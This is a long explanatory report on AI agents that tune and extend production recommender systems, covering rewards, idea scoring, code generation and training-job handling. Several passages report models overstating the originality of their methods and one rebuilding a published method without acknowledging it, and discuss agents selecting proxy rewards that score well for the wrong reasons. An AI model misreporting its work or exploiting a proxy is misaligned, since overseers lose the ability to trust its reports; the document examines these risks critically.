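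Overall, participants slightly preferred the algorithm's choices, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, they disfavored the algorithm's choices by 0.18 standard deviations. The tweets it chose also expressed more anger (0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility toward the other political side (0.24). Twitter's internal A/B tests had found that the algorithm increased time on the platform, so a team that judged it by time spent would have considered it a success.

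The study covers one moment on one platform, and its participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. Stated preferences have drawbacks too. When Milli and colleagues reordered the same tweets by what people said they wanted, the feed became less angry and less partisan, but the drop in partisanship came mainly from showing fewer tweets from the other political side. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) did not find this side effect among young adults who arranged their own news feeds. Their feeds differed from an engagement-based feed even more than a random feed did, yet included about as much content from across the political spectrum.

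A more recent study, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), compared feeds with people's broader values. In the fall of 2024, 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) rated the importance of 19 basic values, such as caring and tradition, and a language model identified which values each post expressed. The values in posts from accounts that participants followed correlated moderately with their own, at 0.302 on average. The values that the algorithm promoted from among those posts correlated slightly negatively with participants' own, at −0.150 (95% confidence interval −0.169 to −0.132). The correlation was −0.229 for Democrats and −0.041 for Republicans. In a replication, it was still negative for Democrats but slightly positive for Republicans.

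Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are part of the cause. People mostly like and repost things that match their values, but they often reply to argue. Code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. The explanation is untested, and the data on individual behavior cover only 961 actions by 149 people. If this explanation is right, one weight in a ranking formula caused much of the damage, and the agents at YouTube and Discover adjust weights like that one.

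It also complicates the case for rewarding active engagement. Participants in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop generally thought that actions requiring effort, such as writing a long comment, were better signs than quick ones that a user would keep coming back. But an angry reply also takes effort, so YouTube's new factor could help or harm users, depending on which actions it counts.

The strongest causal evidence comes from a randomized experiment led by William Brady and published in *Nature*, which Northwestern University summarizes in *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026). For eight weeks around the 2024 US election, 2,000 users of the social network Bluesky each saw one of three feeds: one ranked by predicted engagement, one in reverse chronological order, and one that reduced the influence of extreme and very frequent posters. Compared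 with the chronological feed, the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. After the election, users of the third feed reported enjoying Bluesky more than users of the engagement feed did.

The engagement feed did not significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared, so a test that tracked only those actions would have missed the difference in enjoyment. But Bluesky's users lean left and the period was unusually political, so the effect may be smaller for a feed of cooking videos. None of these studies examined a reward that an agent wrote.

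### Surveys, retention and guardrails as checks

People wrote Twitter's ranking formulas, and human-written rewards have long relied on proxies. In 2012, YouTube's engineers replaced a click-based goal with one that combined clicks and watch time. Clicks fell at first, but retention later rose. Netflix's *GenRec* (2026) uses rewards that estimate long-term satisfaction from short-term behavior. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a similar approach at Pinterest, including negative rewards for behavior that predicts poor long-term outcomes. An agent's reward is not necessarily worse than these, and companies can apply the same checks to it.

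One check is to ask users. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a ranking model at Kuaishou trained partly on answers to the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" In a seven-day live test on two parts of the service, satisfied answers rose by 0.929% and 0.531%, and dissatisfied answers fell by 0.652% and 1.129%. Watch time also rose, by 0.563% and 0.456%, so reported satisfaction improved without a loss of engagement.

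But answers are scarce. Kuaishou shows the question on about 0.5% of video views, and fewer than 2% of those produce a response, so there is at most one answer per 10,000 views. If 70% of answers are "satisfied", detecting a relative rise of 0.5% in that share with the usual statistical standards would take about 270,000 answers in each arm of a test, or 2.7 billion views. A large platform could do this for a few of the most promising rewards, but hardly for every one an agent proposes.

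The question also appears only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the middle of the video, so a reward that made dissatisfied people leave before then could raise the share of satisfied answers. Some platforms predict the missing answers, but one company at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop said the correlation between predicted and actual answers was typically about 0.2, which means the predictions explain about 4% of the variation in actual answers.

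Retention is harder to inflate, since people have to choose to come back, but it takes a long time to measure. Facebook once removed several quality terms, including one against clickbait, from the ranking formula for a random group of users. After one month, these users saw about 0.4% more posts than others, but after two years they were less active. At YouTube, a change that demoted "trashy" videos cut watch time by 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months watch time was higher than in the comparison group. Launch tests typically last one or two weeks, according to Cunningham and colleagues, and would have pointed to the wrong decision in both cases. YouTube's agent tuned its four reward numbers within two weeks.

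Guardrail metrics protect users only from harms that the metrics capture. Jiang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A/B Agent*, describe an agent at Kuaishou that revises the strategy for recommending products in short videos after each live test. It rates each strategy as follows:

$$U=\sum_{j\in\text{core}} w_j\,\rho_j\,\Delta y_j\;-\;\lambda\sum_{k\in\text{guard}} w_k\max(0,\,-\rho_k\,\Delta y_k)$$

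Here Δ*y* is the measured change in a metric, *w* is the metric's importance, and *λ* sets the penalty for harming a guardrail. The confidence weight *ρ* runs from 0 to 1 and scales down uncertain results. With a *ρ* of 0.3, a measured loss of 1.1% counts as 0.33%. The agent thus gives a possible harm less weight when the evidence is unclear, although a cautious team might want to give it more.

The table compares the second and fifth strategies the agent tried, with confidence intervals in brackets. Each strategy ran on 10% of live traffic.

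| Metric | Strategy 2 | Strategy 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales (the core metric) | +2.566% [0.20, 4.93] | +4.829% [2.38, 7.27] |
| Watch time | −0.033% [−0.20, 0.13] | +0.078% [−0.08, 0.23] |
| Live-stream sales | −1.136% [−2.51, 0.24] | +0.812% [−0.43, 2.05] |
| Platform-wide sales | −0.115% [−0.78, 0.55] | +0.188% [−0.38, 0.76] |
| Platform-wide orders | −0.086% [−0.41, 0.24] | +0.288% [−0.01, 0.59] |

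Jiang and colleagues emphasize that the fifth strategy improved every guardrail, but every guardrail interval in the table includes zero, so either strategy may have left the guardrails unchanged. All four guardrails measure watching or buying, so even precise results would not show whether people were happier with what they saw.

### When an agent tries many more rewards

These checks worked well enough when engineers tested a few ideas. Wang and colleagues put the agents' rate at about 100 experiments a week, at least ten times the engineers' rate. The more rewards an agent tries, the more likely it is to find one that scores well for the wrong reasons.

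A simple model shows when this matters. Suppose each candidate reward has a true value to users, and its proxy score is that value plus a random error. Both the true value and the error follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The agent picks the candidate with the highest score. Now suppose 2% of candidates are instead traps, which outscore every ordinary candidate but have a true value of −1.

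| | Best of 10 candidates | Best of 100 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy score of the winner, no traps | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| True value of the winner, no traps | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| Chance of at least one trap | 18% | 87% |
| Average true value of the winner, with traps | 0.7 | −0.6 |

A wider search helps users if none of the candidate rewards are traps, although the proxy increasingly overstates the benefit, but it leaves users worse off on average if some are. An agent that tries ten times as many rewards as people do will choose a trap far more often, even if each one is no more likely to be a trap. Pointing out that people's rewards have the same flaw is therefore only a partial defense of using an agent.

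Nobody has published an estimate of how common such traps are. Live tests will catch those that lower a measured metric within a week or two, but will miss rewards like Facebook's formula without the clickbait term, which looked better after a month and worse after two years. Surveys also become weaker checks once they are part of the search. YouTube's reward persona can draw on roughly 100 signals and combinations, including survey answers, and if a reward is built to raise a survey score, that score is no longer independent evidence for the reward.

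A company could reduce the risk by keeping some evidence away from the agent. It could reserve one survey question that no reward or agent uses, ask it only about the final candidates, and keep a random group of users on the old reward for a year. This would take little engineering time, and the records would help a platform that is legally required to assess harm to users. Neither the YouTube team nor the Discover team reports doing this.

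## Finding ideas worth testing

Most ideas for improving a mature ranking model fail. *AgentX* reports that 374 ideas at Kuaishou produced ten launchable changes, or about one in 37. Testing an idea can take hours of training on expensive machines, so an agent needs good sources of ideas and a way to discard weak ones before training.

### Where the ideas come from

YouTube's agent tended to propose what Wang and colleagues call "generic textbook improvements" when it had no record of earlier trials. The production systems therefore give their agents information about the particular model and its history.

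Meta's REA gets ideas from a database of past experiments, including failures, and from a research agent that studies a model's current configuration and proposes changes. The research agent also draws on the database. Meta reports that REA's most effective improvements combined a change in architecture with a technique for more efficient training, and attributes these combinations to the use of both sources.

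Meta's A-MLE also has tools that analyze the model itself. One examines the model's internal state and might find, for example, a layer whose outputs are almost always zero. Another looks for waste in training. A separate tool retrieves recent papers. A language model then scores each idea for novelty and feasibility. Gao and colleagues stress that the analysis must use the current version of the model, because an idea that suits the previous baseline rarely works unchanged on a new one.

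Kuaishou's AgentX has four sources, and each can rule out a different kind of bad idea.

| Source | What it contains | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Past experiments | Launch reviews, business definitions, lessons from failures | An idea that already failed under another name |
| System knowledge | A wiki of features, pipelines and settings, with links to the original code | An idea that needs an input the system lacks |
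| Data analysis | Past reports and new database queries | An idea aimed at a group too small to matter |
| Papers | Individual claims, labeled by strength of evidence | A technique that breaks Kuaishou's training rules |

The labels in the last row show, for example, whether researchers tested a component separately or only asserted its benefit. AgentX describes Kuaishou's own model in the same format it uses for papers, so it can check whether a published technique would fit. If a proposal keeps the model's existing inputs, training can start from the production model's weights instead of from scratch.

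### How AgentX scores its ideas

The sources are not equally useful for every idea. Launch records matter most for an idea that someone may have tried before, while system knowledge matters most for one that depends on a particular piece of code. AgentX therefore weights the sources separately for each candidate:

$$E(c\mid q)=\sum_{k}\alpha_k(q,c)\,e_k(c),\qquad \alpha_k\ge 0,\quad \sum_k\alpha_k=1$$

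Here *c* is the candidate, *q* is the six-field record of the request, and *k* runs over the four sources. The evidence score *e_k*, from 0 to 1, measures how well source *k* supports the candidate. The weight *α_k* reflects how relevant and reliable that source is for this candidate. The total, *E*, is one term in the final score:

$$S(c\mid q)=\lambda_o O+\lambda_b B+\lambda_f F+\lambda_h H+\lambda_e E-\lambda_r R$$

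Suppose the request is to increase the time new users spend in the app. One candidate idea is an attention layer from a recent paper, which picks out the most relevant videos in a user's watch history. The other is a completion weight, which makes the predicted chance of finishing a video count for more during a user's first week. All the numbers in the next two tables are invented.

| Source | Attention layer: weight × evidence | Completion weight: weight × evidence |
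|---|---|---|
| Past experiments | 0.2 × 0.5 | 0.4 × 0.8 |
| System knowledge | 0.2 × 0.8 | 0.2 × 0.9 |
| Data analysis | 0.2 × 0.2 | 0.3 × 0.7 |
| Papers | 0.4 × 0.9 | 0.1 × 0.3 |
| **Total evidence, *E*** | **0.66** | **0.74** |

The attention layer does well on papers but badly on data analysis, since new users have little watch history for it to work with.

| Term | Meaning | λ | Attention layer | Completion weight |
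|---|---|---|---|---|
| *O* | Fit with the main objective | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| *B* | Correct use of business concepts | 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| *F* | Feasibility | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| *H* | Completeness of the instructions for the coding agent | 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| *E* | Total evidence | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| *R* | Risk, such as duplication or too broad a scope | 0.20 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| ***S*** | **Final score** | | **0.55** | **0.74** |

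The completion weight scores higher than the attention layer, mainly because it is easier to build. Feasibility and completeness account for more than half of the gap, and evidence for only about an eighth. A formula like this tends to favor familiar ideas, because engineers already know how to implement them. The choice of source weights also matters, since the attention layer's evidence score would fall from 0.66 to 0.51 with the source weights used for the completion weight.

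AgentX avoids throwing away every idea that isn't ready by sorting candidates into three states:

- **Ready to implement:** the idea has a specific target, a known place in the system and enough evidence for review.
- **Probe first:** the idea is promising but needs a particular check, such as a database query or a trial run.
- **Backlog:** the idea depends on data, infrastructure or models that Kuaishou does not yet have.

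The attention layer would probably belong in the second group. A query could count how many new users have watched, say, 20 videos, and AgentX could promote or drop the idea based on that count. Only ready candidates that pass a further set of checks go to a human reviewer.

After each round, AgentX adds rejected ideas, duplicates and mechanisms it has already covered to an "avoid set", so that it looks for new ideas in the next round instead of rewording the same suggestions. *RecEvolve* (2026) describes agents working on a production retrieval model. That system similarly checks whether ideas are feasible before committing any computing power to them.

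### Trip.com's vote among three language models

Trip.com has GPT-5.2, Gemini Pro 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 vote on the two decisions with the highest stakes: which idea to try next, and whether to keep or undo a change. Each model receives the same information and gives an answer with a short reason. The majority wins, but if the models disagree about the direction, a human scientist decides. Wu and Hsieh report that this happened in a small fraction of cases. A single model handles routine work such as writing code.

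The scientists first redesigned the ranking model around a transformer, a network that relates each item in a sequence to the others. They then showed this design to the agents and suggested to them that earlier gains had come mainly from making the transformer larger. The agents produced every later version in this table. Gains are in AUC multiplied by 100, so 0.118 means a rise of 0.00118.

| Version | Main change | Gain over V1 |
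|---|---|---|
| V1 | Average of each sequence of past behavior | 0 |
| V2 (human design) | Transformer with separate sequences of 40 items | +0.118 |
| V3.0 | V2 plus information about each item's position | +0.071 |
| V3.1 | One combined sequence of 200 items | +0.068 |
| V3.2 | Lower learning rate | +0.159 |
| V3.3 | Labels for the type of sequence each item came from | +0.179 |
| V3.4 | Information about time | +0.181 |
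| V3.5 | Learning rate that changes in four phases | +0.201 |

The agents' first two versions were worse than the human design. V3.1 looked like a failed architecture, but the agents tested whether the inherited learning rate was the problem. Lowering it more than doubled the gain. Wu and Hsieh suggest that a team with slower experiments might have abandoned the design before testing the learning rate.

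The agents added 0.083 to the human gain of 0.118 in about a week, but each figure comes from a single run, and Wu and Hsieh acknowledge that the difference between V3.3 and V3.4 is too small to distinguish from noise. The table doesn't include the human design with the lower learning rate, so some of the improvement may have come from that rate rather than the combined sequence. The agents used about 1,650 GPU-hours, compared with roughly 150 for the human redesign, and the scientist sometimes redirected them. Trip.com tested V3.5 online only together with other changes, so its separate effect on users is unknown.

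These results also can't show whether three votes are better than one, because Trip.com ran the loop only once. Wu and Hsieh point out that equal votes make sense only if the models are about equally good. Once Claude Fable 5 was ahead of its rivals, two weaker models could have outvoted it. Wu and Hsieh suggest giving better models' votes more weight, or letting the best model lead while the others criticize, but they have tested neither.

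### Which information helped at YouTube

YouTube's agents share an Experiment Journal, which records every configuration they have tried, along with each one's offline score and any live results. Their prompt lists the entries with the best offline scores first. Each entry describes its configuration only by what changed from the production model, so roughly 100 entries fit in one prompt. The agents also start each day with the best findings from the day before.

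Wang and colleagues tested how much this information matters by removing parts of it. They ran each variant six times on the task of improving the optimizer, with 70 ideas per run. The table gives the average loss in standard deviations, with the published intervals in brackets. Zero is roughly the average of all the variants, and lower is better.

| Variant | Normalized loss |
|---|---|
| Standard: Gemini 2.5 Pro, full history, best results first | −0.84 [−1.70, −0.01] |
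| Only the five best results | −0.72 [−1.49, 0.05] |
| No instruction to act as an expert engineer | −0.52 [−1.43, 0.38] |
| Full history in order of time | 0.06 [−0.93, 1.05] |
| Only the single best result | 0.11 [−0.76, 0.98] |
| Smaller language model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 0.85 [0.66, 1.05] |
| No history | 1.05 [0.94, 1.16] |

The standard agent clearly did better than the smaller model and the agent with no history, since its whole interval is below theirs. The other differences from the standard agent could be chance. Sorting the history improved the average by 0.90, for example, but the margin of error on that difference is about 1.3 if the runs were independent. Reducing the margin to 0.90 would take about twice as many runs.

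Wang and colleagues draw stronger conclusions than this evidence supports. They conclude that a full, sorted history is better than a shorter or unsorted one, and that the instruction to act as an expert is "critical for model quality". A history of only the five best results worked almost as well as the full one. The test also measured only offline loss for one component, and history may matter more or less when the agent is designing an architecture or a reward.

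### Getting an agent to try larger changes

Even with a good history, YouTube's agent drifted toward tiny adjustments, such as proposing a learning rate of 0.1 and then one of 0.11. A list of past successes may encourage this, because a small variation on the best entry is likely to score nearly as well. But an agent that only makes such variations will never find a better optimizer or a different structure.

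The engineers responded by telling the agent to "balance exploration, exploitation, and innovation" and asking for a set number of proposals of each kind. The separate quotas prevent the agent from filling its whole list with safe adjustments. Wang and colleagues call the instruction critical, but their ablation does not include a variant without it.

At Meta, the effect of a prompt depended on the language model. Gao and colleagues kept the rest of A-MLE the same and compared several models, all now more than a year old. With an ordinary prompt, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5 explored most boldly, while the Claude Sonnet models were cautious. With a stressful, competitive prompt, Sonnet 4.0 achieved the largest improvement of any combination of model and prompt, but GPT-5 became more conservative and lost most of its earlier gains. A team that switches models should therefore retest its prompts.

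### Transferring proven techniques between models

A-MLE's results suggest that trying a wider mix of ideas helps more than searching longer for one kind. The table shows three explorations of a small experimental ranking model at Meta.

| Exploration | Reduction in offline error | Change in training speed |
|---|---|---|
| One idea for enlarging the architecture | 0.44% | About zero |
| Several rounds of architecture ideas | 0.58% | About zero |
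| Architecture and training-efficiency ideas | 2.56% | +0.42% |

Extra rounds of architecture search added little, while the combined search achieved more than four times as much. One possible reason is that more efficient training offsets the extra computation needed for a larger or more complex model, which would fit the nearly unchanged training speed. But the combined search used a later generation of A-MLE, and Gao and colleagues do not say whether all three had the same computing budget. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a better agent or more experiments.

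Gao and colleagues report results for Meta's other ads models by family of technique. They use "many" for at least eight models, "several" for three to seven, and "few" for at most two. To pass, a candidate needed a statistically significant offline gain and a human reviewer's approval without rework.

| Technique family | Models attempted | Passed review |
|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised pretraining (learning patterns from data without labels) | Many | Majority |
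| Changes to the optimizer or loss | Many | Mixed |
| Embedding-based features (inputs that represent an item as a list of numbers) | Several | Majority |
| Token-mixing architectures (layers that combine information across inputs) | Several | Mixed |
| Larger architectures | Few | Mixed |

The agent did best when it took a technique that had worked on one Meta model and tried it for the first time on a similar model. Such a technique has already worked with Meta's data and infrastructure, while one from a new paper might not. Plenty of pairings of model and technique also remain untried. A-MLE finds them by matching a model's description against records of which techniques worked on which kinds of model.

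A-MLE struggled with models whose baseline had recently changed substantially, because its ideas still suited the old version. For example, a technique that fixed a weakness elsewhere has nothing left to improve if the new baseline already corrects that weakness. An agent can reduce this problem by rereading the current configuration before each round, although the baseline can still change during an experiment.

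### Are the ideas new?

The known parts of what YouTube's agent discovered closely resemble earlier work, although Wang and colleagues credit it with finding "novel architectural components". They note that the two-branch design resembles gated linear units, an established technique. The 1.10% gain on the second surface came from a "Wide & Deep" model, a type of recommender that Google researchers published in 2016. RMSprop, the optimizer the agent chose for the main surface, dates from 2012. The reward factor for active engagement may be more original, since it depends on YouTube's own signals, but too much of the formula is secret for outsiders to tell.

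Wu and Hsieh are more modest about Trip.com's results. The most useful proposals were standard practice in language and image models but missing from the company's ranking system. They suggest that agents can act as "cross-disciplinary connectors", because ranking engineers mostly read work in their own field. Borrowing techniques this way is valuable even if the agent invents nothing, although a company will eventually have fewer proven techniques left to try.

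Benchmarks also suggest that agents recombine existing ideas more than they invent new ones. *AutoRSE* (2026) gave agents six industrial-grade recommendation tasks. For each task, they had one GPU and 12 hours to improve a strong published algorithm. Most of the gains came from engineering refinements, and *AutoRSE* identifies idea generation as the main bottleneck, though the short time limit probably favored refinements. The AI company Prime Intellect gave agents days to find ways to train a small language model in fewer steps. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 did far better than the other models, but no run produced a fundamentally new method.

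The research group Epoch AI tested invention more directly by asking GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to develop a new way of improving a language model after its initial training, with 3,000 GPU-hours each (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access.

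Sol's method produced 35% of SDPO's gain, or 15% after an adjustment for slower training. Sol seems to have copied earlier techniques in designing it. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. In their write-ups, both models overstated how original their methods were, even where their own reasoning showed that they had borrowed from existing work. An engineer who needs to know whether a proposal is new will have to check it against the literature.

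This was a hard test, because Epoch chose for comparison a human success that many human researchers with the same computing budget would also fail to match. The test also concerned language models, where a ranking team's past experiments would not help. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that the agents at YouTube and Trip.com could have invented their best ideas without drawing on earlier work.

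Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, showed signs of having memorized the SDPO paper, but neither matched its result. Astra scored highest by rebuilding part of the method without acknowledging it, while Fable 5.1 tried SDPO and gave up after several failed experiments. Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas also remains a bottleneck, whereas *AutoRSE* identifies generating them as the main difficulty. The findings may differ because *AutoRSE*'s agents started from a working algorithm, while Epoch's had to build a new method and get it to work.

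## Writing the code and running the training jobs

Once people approve an idea, the agent has to turn it into working code and train a model with it. Current language models write ordinary code well. They have more trouble fitting that code into a company's own software, where many mistakes produce no error message, and keeping a training job running for hours or days on shared machines.

### Small changes instead of whole files

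For each proposal, YouTube's agent writes a short explanation and a "delta", which contains only what should change in the current configuration. The two-branch design, for example, replaced a line that stacked two layers of 128 units. In simplified form, the new code was:

```
shared = relu(dense(inputs, 128))
value  = dense(shared, 32)
gate   = sigmoid(dense(shared, 32))
output = value * gate
```

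The sigmoid function keeps each gate value between 0 and 1.

When Wang and colleagues asked for the complete configuration file instead, the agent often left out essential settings it had no reason to change, or introduced syntax errors. A full rewrite gives the agent a chance to make a mistake on every line. If it got each line right 99.99% of the time, a 1,000-line file would contain an error about 10% of the time, and a ten-line change about 0.1% of the time. A short change is also easier for an engineer to review.

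Li and colleagues limit each candidate to one coherent change, so that a good or bad result has a single cause. Every accepted change is a separate commit (a saved version of the code), which lets engineers rebuild the final model step by step. Malformed edits almost disappeared in their second campaign, after they replaced the full, unorganized history of past experiments with a shorter summary and imposed a strict output format. The team made both changes together, so it is unclear which helped more.

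### Limiting what each agent has to know

Long prompts cause errors even when everything in them is correct. YouTube's single agent began to hallucinate at about 400,000 tokens, and Meta had a similar problem with an agent that adds new columns of data to its recommendation systems. *The Thin Orchestrator* (Rath, Jindal and Verma, 2026) explains that each new column requires matching changes in three code repositories and three programming languages, across up to six processing stages. The first version of the agent had all the rules for this work in its prompt. It did well in demonstrations, but in production it mixed up the rules, for example by naming a field according to another system's conventions.

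Meta also tried a different single agent. It succeeded 70–80% of the time when an engineer wrote a custom prompt for each job, and 10–20% of the time otherwise.

The replacement is a router of about 1,300 lines that directs more than 20 workflows to 14 specialist agents. Each specialist sees only the information for its own part of the work. The router follows the same steps for every request:

1. Read the instructions for the relevant specialist.
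2. Check whether the requested column already exists.
3. Ask the user for any required details.
4. Fill in what it can from existing configurations.
5. Check for active warnings and required reviewers.
6. Pass the task to the specialist.
7. Report success or any errors.

Only the sixth step uses a language model's reasoning. Fixed templates also set the order of the work, so one specialist cannot start filling a column with data before another specialist has defined and validated it.

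Rath and colleagues cite a Mount Sinai study in which a coordinated group of agents kept 65.3% accuracy on batches of 80 tasks, while single agents fell to 16.6%. This result supports keeping tasks separate, although handling 80 tasks at once differs from handling one task with many rules.

A-MLE uses one agent with a library of skills, each with a defined input and output, instead of splitting the work among several agents. Tencent's RecSys Factory has 29 skill files, which give the language model small decisions to make, such as which table of training examples to refresh. The files also list known pitfalls. A program collects these into a store of 400 entries, which the agent consults whenever it makes a plan. The amount of irrelevant material in a prompt may therefore matter more than the number of agents.

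### How AgentX writes production code

The completion weight, an invented example, makes the predicted chance of finishing a video count for more during a user's first week. If Kuaishou approves it, *AgentX* starts with a plan that specifies which files may change, which signals the code needs, where the code belongs in the ranking process and which switch will control it. The agent then writes the code in small pieces and checks it with a set of tools. Kuaishou's engineers write ranking rules in a special-purpose language, so ordinary tools would miss some mistakes.

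| Check or rule | Mistake it guards against |
|---|---|
| Look up every feature name before using it | Reading a feature that does not exist |
| Run a checker on ranking-language calls | Inventing an operation or giving it the wrong inputs |
| Check the C++ code | Breaking the compiler's rules or the project's conventions |
| Compare the change with known registration patterns | Writing a scoring rule that the live system never calls |
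| Put new behavior behind a switch that is off by default | Changing what users see as soon as the code is merged |
| Do a dry run | Submitting code that fails to build or to work with the rest of the system |

Before AgentX enforced the first rule, the agent could invent plausible names such as "author live cpm boost". This mistake is especially dangerous because a compiler will not catch an invented name if the program looks it up only at runtime, and a reviewer may not notice it either.

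In the completion-weight example, the code needs to know how many days ago a user joined. Suppose the agent guesses the name of that field, and the system returns zero for any name it does not recognize. Every user then appears to have joined today. The new rule adds 0.3 times the predicted chance of completion to a video's score, but only for users in their first week. These numbers are invented:

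| | Short clip | Documentary | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 0.50 | 0.60 | |
| Predicted chance of completion | 80% | 20% | |
| New user, correct field | 0.74 | 0.66 | Short clip |
| Long-time user, correct field | 0.50 | 0.60 | Documentary |
| Long-time user, invented field | 0.74 | 0.66 | Short clip |

The faulty code ranks videos correctly for new users, so a test on a new account would find nothing wrong. But long-time users would get a ranking that nobody intended. If the A/B test went badly, the team might also reject a good idea because the code implemented it incorrectly.

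Because the switch is off by default, an ordinary dry run would never reach the new code. AgentX therefore keeps two versions. The feature branch contains the clean code, and the debug branch adds only logging and a setting that forces the switch on. The agent dry-runs the debug version, checks the logs, then dry-runs the clean version and submits it for merging. If a dry run fails, the agent must first work out whether the fault is in the clean code, the debug settings or the infrastructure. It may not fix the ranking logic on the debug branch, because the fix would be missing from the version that Kuaishou launches.

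Of 106 approved ideas, 100 (94.3%) were coded and reached a live test. *AgentX* attributes more than 95% of the coding failures to infrastructure instead of the agent, but it defines infrastructure broadly. In its breakdown, 35% of the failures were errors in ranking-language code or in the debug switch, 20% broke the C++ compiler's rules, and 15% were badly structured branches in code shared by several ideas. Most engineers would call these coding errors, even if better templates could prevent them. The 94.3% also measures only whether a change was launched, so it would include a scoring rule that the live system never called.

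Such silent faults also occur without agents. At Tencent, Ao and colleagues' agent found an item whose actual weight in the ranking was 67 times lower than the value operators saw in the settings. The agent divided the item's final score by its predicted click rate and compared the result with the configured weight. A similar comparison could reveal that an agent's new code has no effect.

*NOVA* (2026) describes another Tencent system, which generates several versions of a change to a model's architecture. Before training, it rejects versions with semantic violations, which are errors in what the code means that a syntax check would miss. *NOVA* reports that the system produced valid changes at a higher rate than the other agents tested.

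### AgentX's quality score

AgentX rates each piece of coding work on eight factors. Each factor *i* has a score *sᵢ* from 0 to 1, where 1 is best, and a weight *λᵢ*:

$$Q_{\text{code}}=\sum_{i=1}^{8}\lambda_i s_i,\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{8}\lambda_i=1$$

The human intervention score is 1 if nobody had to help and 0 otherwise. The dry-run score is 1 if the agent needed one dry run, 0.5 if it needed two, and 0 if it needed three or more. The other scores fall as the number of errors or corrections rises.

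In this example, the agent invented one feature name, needed an extra round of repairs to match the plan, and passed the dry run on its second attempt. The scores for the first two problems are illustrative.

| Factor | Weight | Score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of C++ shorthand conventions | 0.06 | 1 | 0.06 |
| Violations of required code patterns | 0.12 | 1 | 0.12 |
| Invented feature names | 0.22 | 0.5 | 0.11 |
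| Corrections to ranking-language calls | 0.08 | 1 | 0.08 |
| Corrections to C++ syntax | 0.06 | 1 | 0.06 |
| Extra rounds of repair | 0.18 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| Human intervention | 0.18 | 1 | 0.18 |
| Dry runs | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| **Total** | **1.00** | | **0.75** |

The score is useful for tracking how smoothly the agent works, but it would be a poor test of whether code is safe to launch. A change that scored 0 for invented names but was otherwise perfect would get 0.78, which is higher than the 0.72 for a correct change that needed a person's help and three dry runs.

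### Waiting for jobs that take hours or days

Before it submits a long training job, A-MLE edits a separate copy of the code, runs type checks and unit tests, builds the software and does a short trial run. These checks catch the agent's calls to functions that don't exist, though they use some computing time.

The agent then has to wait. If it stays in an ordinary chat session, it may lose track of the job when the session ends. If it repeatedly asks whether the job has finished, it fills its prompt with useless replies. Meta's REA avoids both problems with a "hibernate-and-wake" mechanism:

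1. An engineer and REA's planner agree on a set of experiments.
2. REA's executor submits a training job and hands the wait to a background system.
3. The agent shuts down.
4. When the job ends, the background system wakes the agent, which continues from its saved state.

A-MLE has a similar "waiting operator", which suspends the agent until an event such as the end of training or the arrival of evaluation results. RecSys Factory also runs no agent process during a wait. A message from the job scheduler or a person starts the agent, which reads its saved state from a database, performs the next step and exits. The benefit is large because waiting for data processing and training jobs takes up 94% of the elapsed time. YouTube uses a simpler schedule in which the agent runs every five minutes to propose changes, start jobs or score results, and a five-minute delay hardly matters when training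 takes hours.

All these methods depend on accurate records. Li and colleagues' system saves each hypothesis with its code version, job number, metrics and the decision to keep or reject it. A restarted agent needs the job number to find the job it was waiting for.

### Telling infrastructure faults from bad experiments

In Li and colleagues' second campaign, 2,798 attempts, or 69% of the total, failed or were retried. These attempts used only about 600 hours of job time, compared with roughly 5,000 hours for completed runs. They lasted about 13 minutes on average, so they wasted little computing time, but they would have constantly interrupted an engineer.

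When a training job fails, the agent has to determine whether the machines or the experiment caused the failure. If the loss was falling normally when the connection dropped, rerunning the same job will probably work. If the loss was rising rapidly, training was diverging, and the proposed change may be the cause.

AgentX makes this decision with ordinary code. The program reads the first 8 megabytes of the training log, the last 256 kilobytes and up to 64 fatal error messages from the middle, then assigns the failure to a category.

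| Type of failure | Examples | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Will recur | Invalid numbers in training, conflicting feature tables, a missing saved model | Abandon the run and record the reason |
| Probably temporary | A log that has stopped growing, a job that the infrastructure aborted | Retry once |
| Language-model service | A failed connection to the model | Switch to another connection |

A conflict between feature tables can cause an abort that looks like an infrastructure fault, so the program checks for errors that would recur before it considers such aborts, which it leaves until last. A separate watchdog program applies the same rules to every job in the batch, so that a stuck run can be handled without waiting for a person.

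REA uses a runbook of common failure patterns to help decide which jobs to drop, and investigates less familiar infrastructure faults itself. It then returns to its plan with the remaining experiments. A-MLE also redirects unused computing power to other ideas when one proves unworkable.

Retry limits keep an agent from spending its budget on a job that can never succeed. Li and colleagues allow two retries, while AgentX allows one. If temporary faults stopped 30% of attempts at random, one retry would raise the completion rate from 70% to 91%, and a second would raise it to 97%. But retries don't help when the code is at fault, and each retry of a four-hour job on 64 GPUs that fails at the end wastes another 256 GPU-hours.

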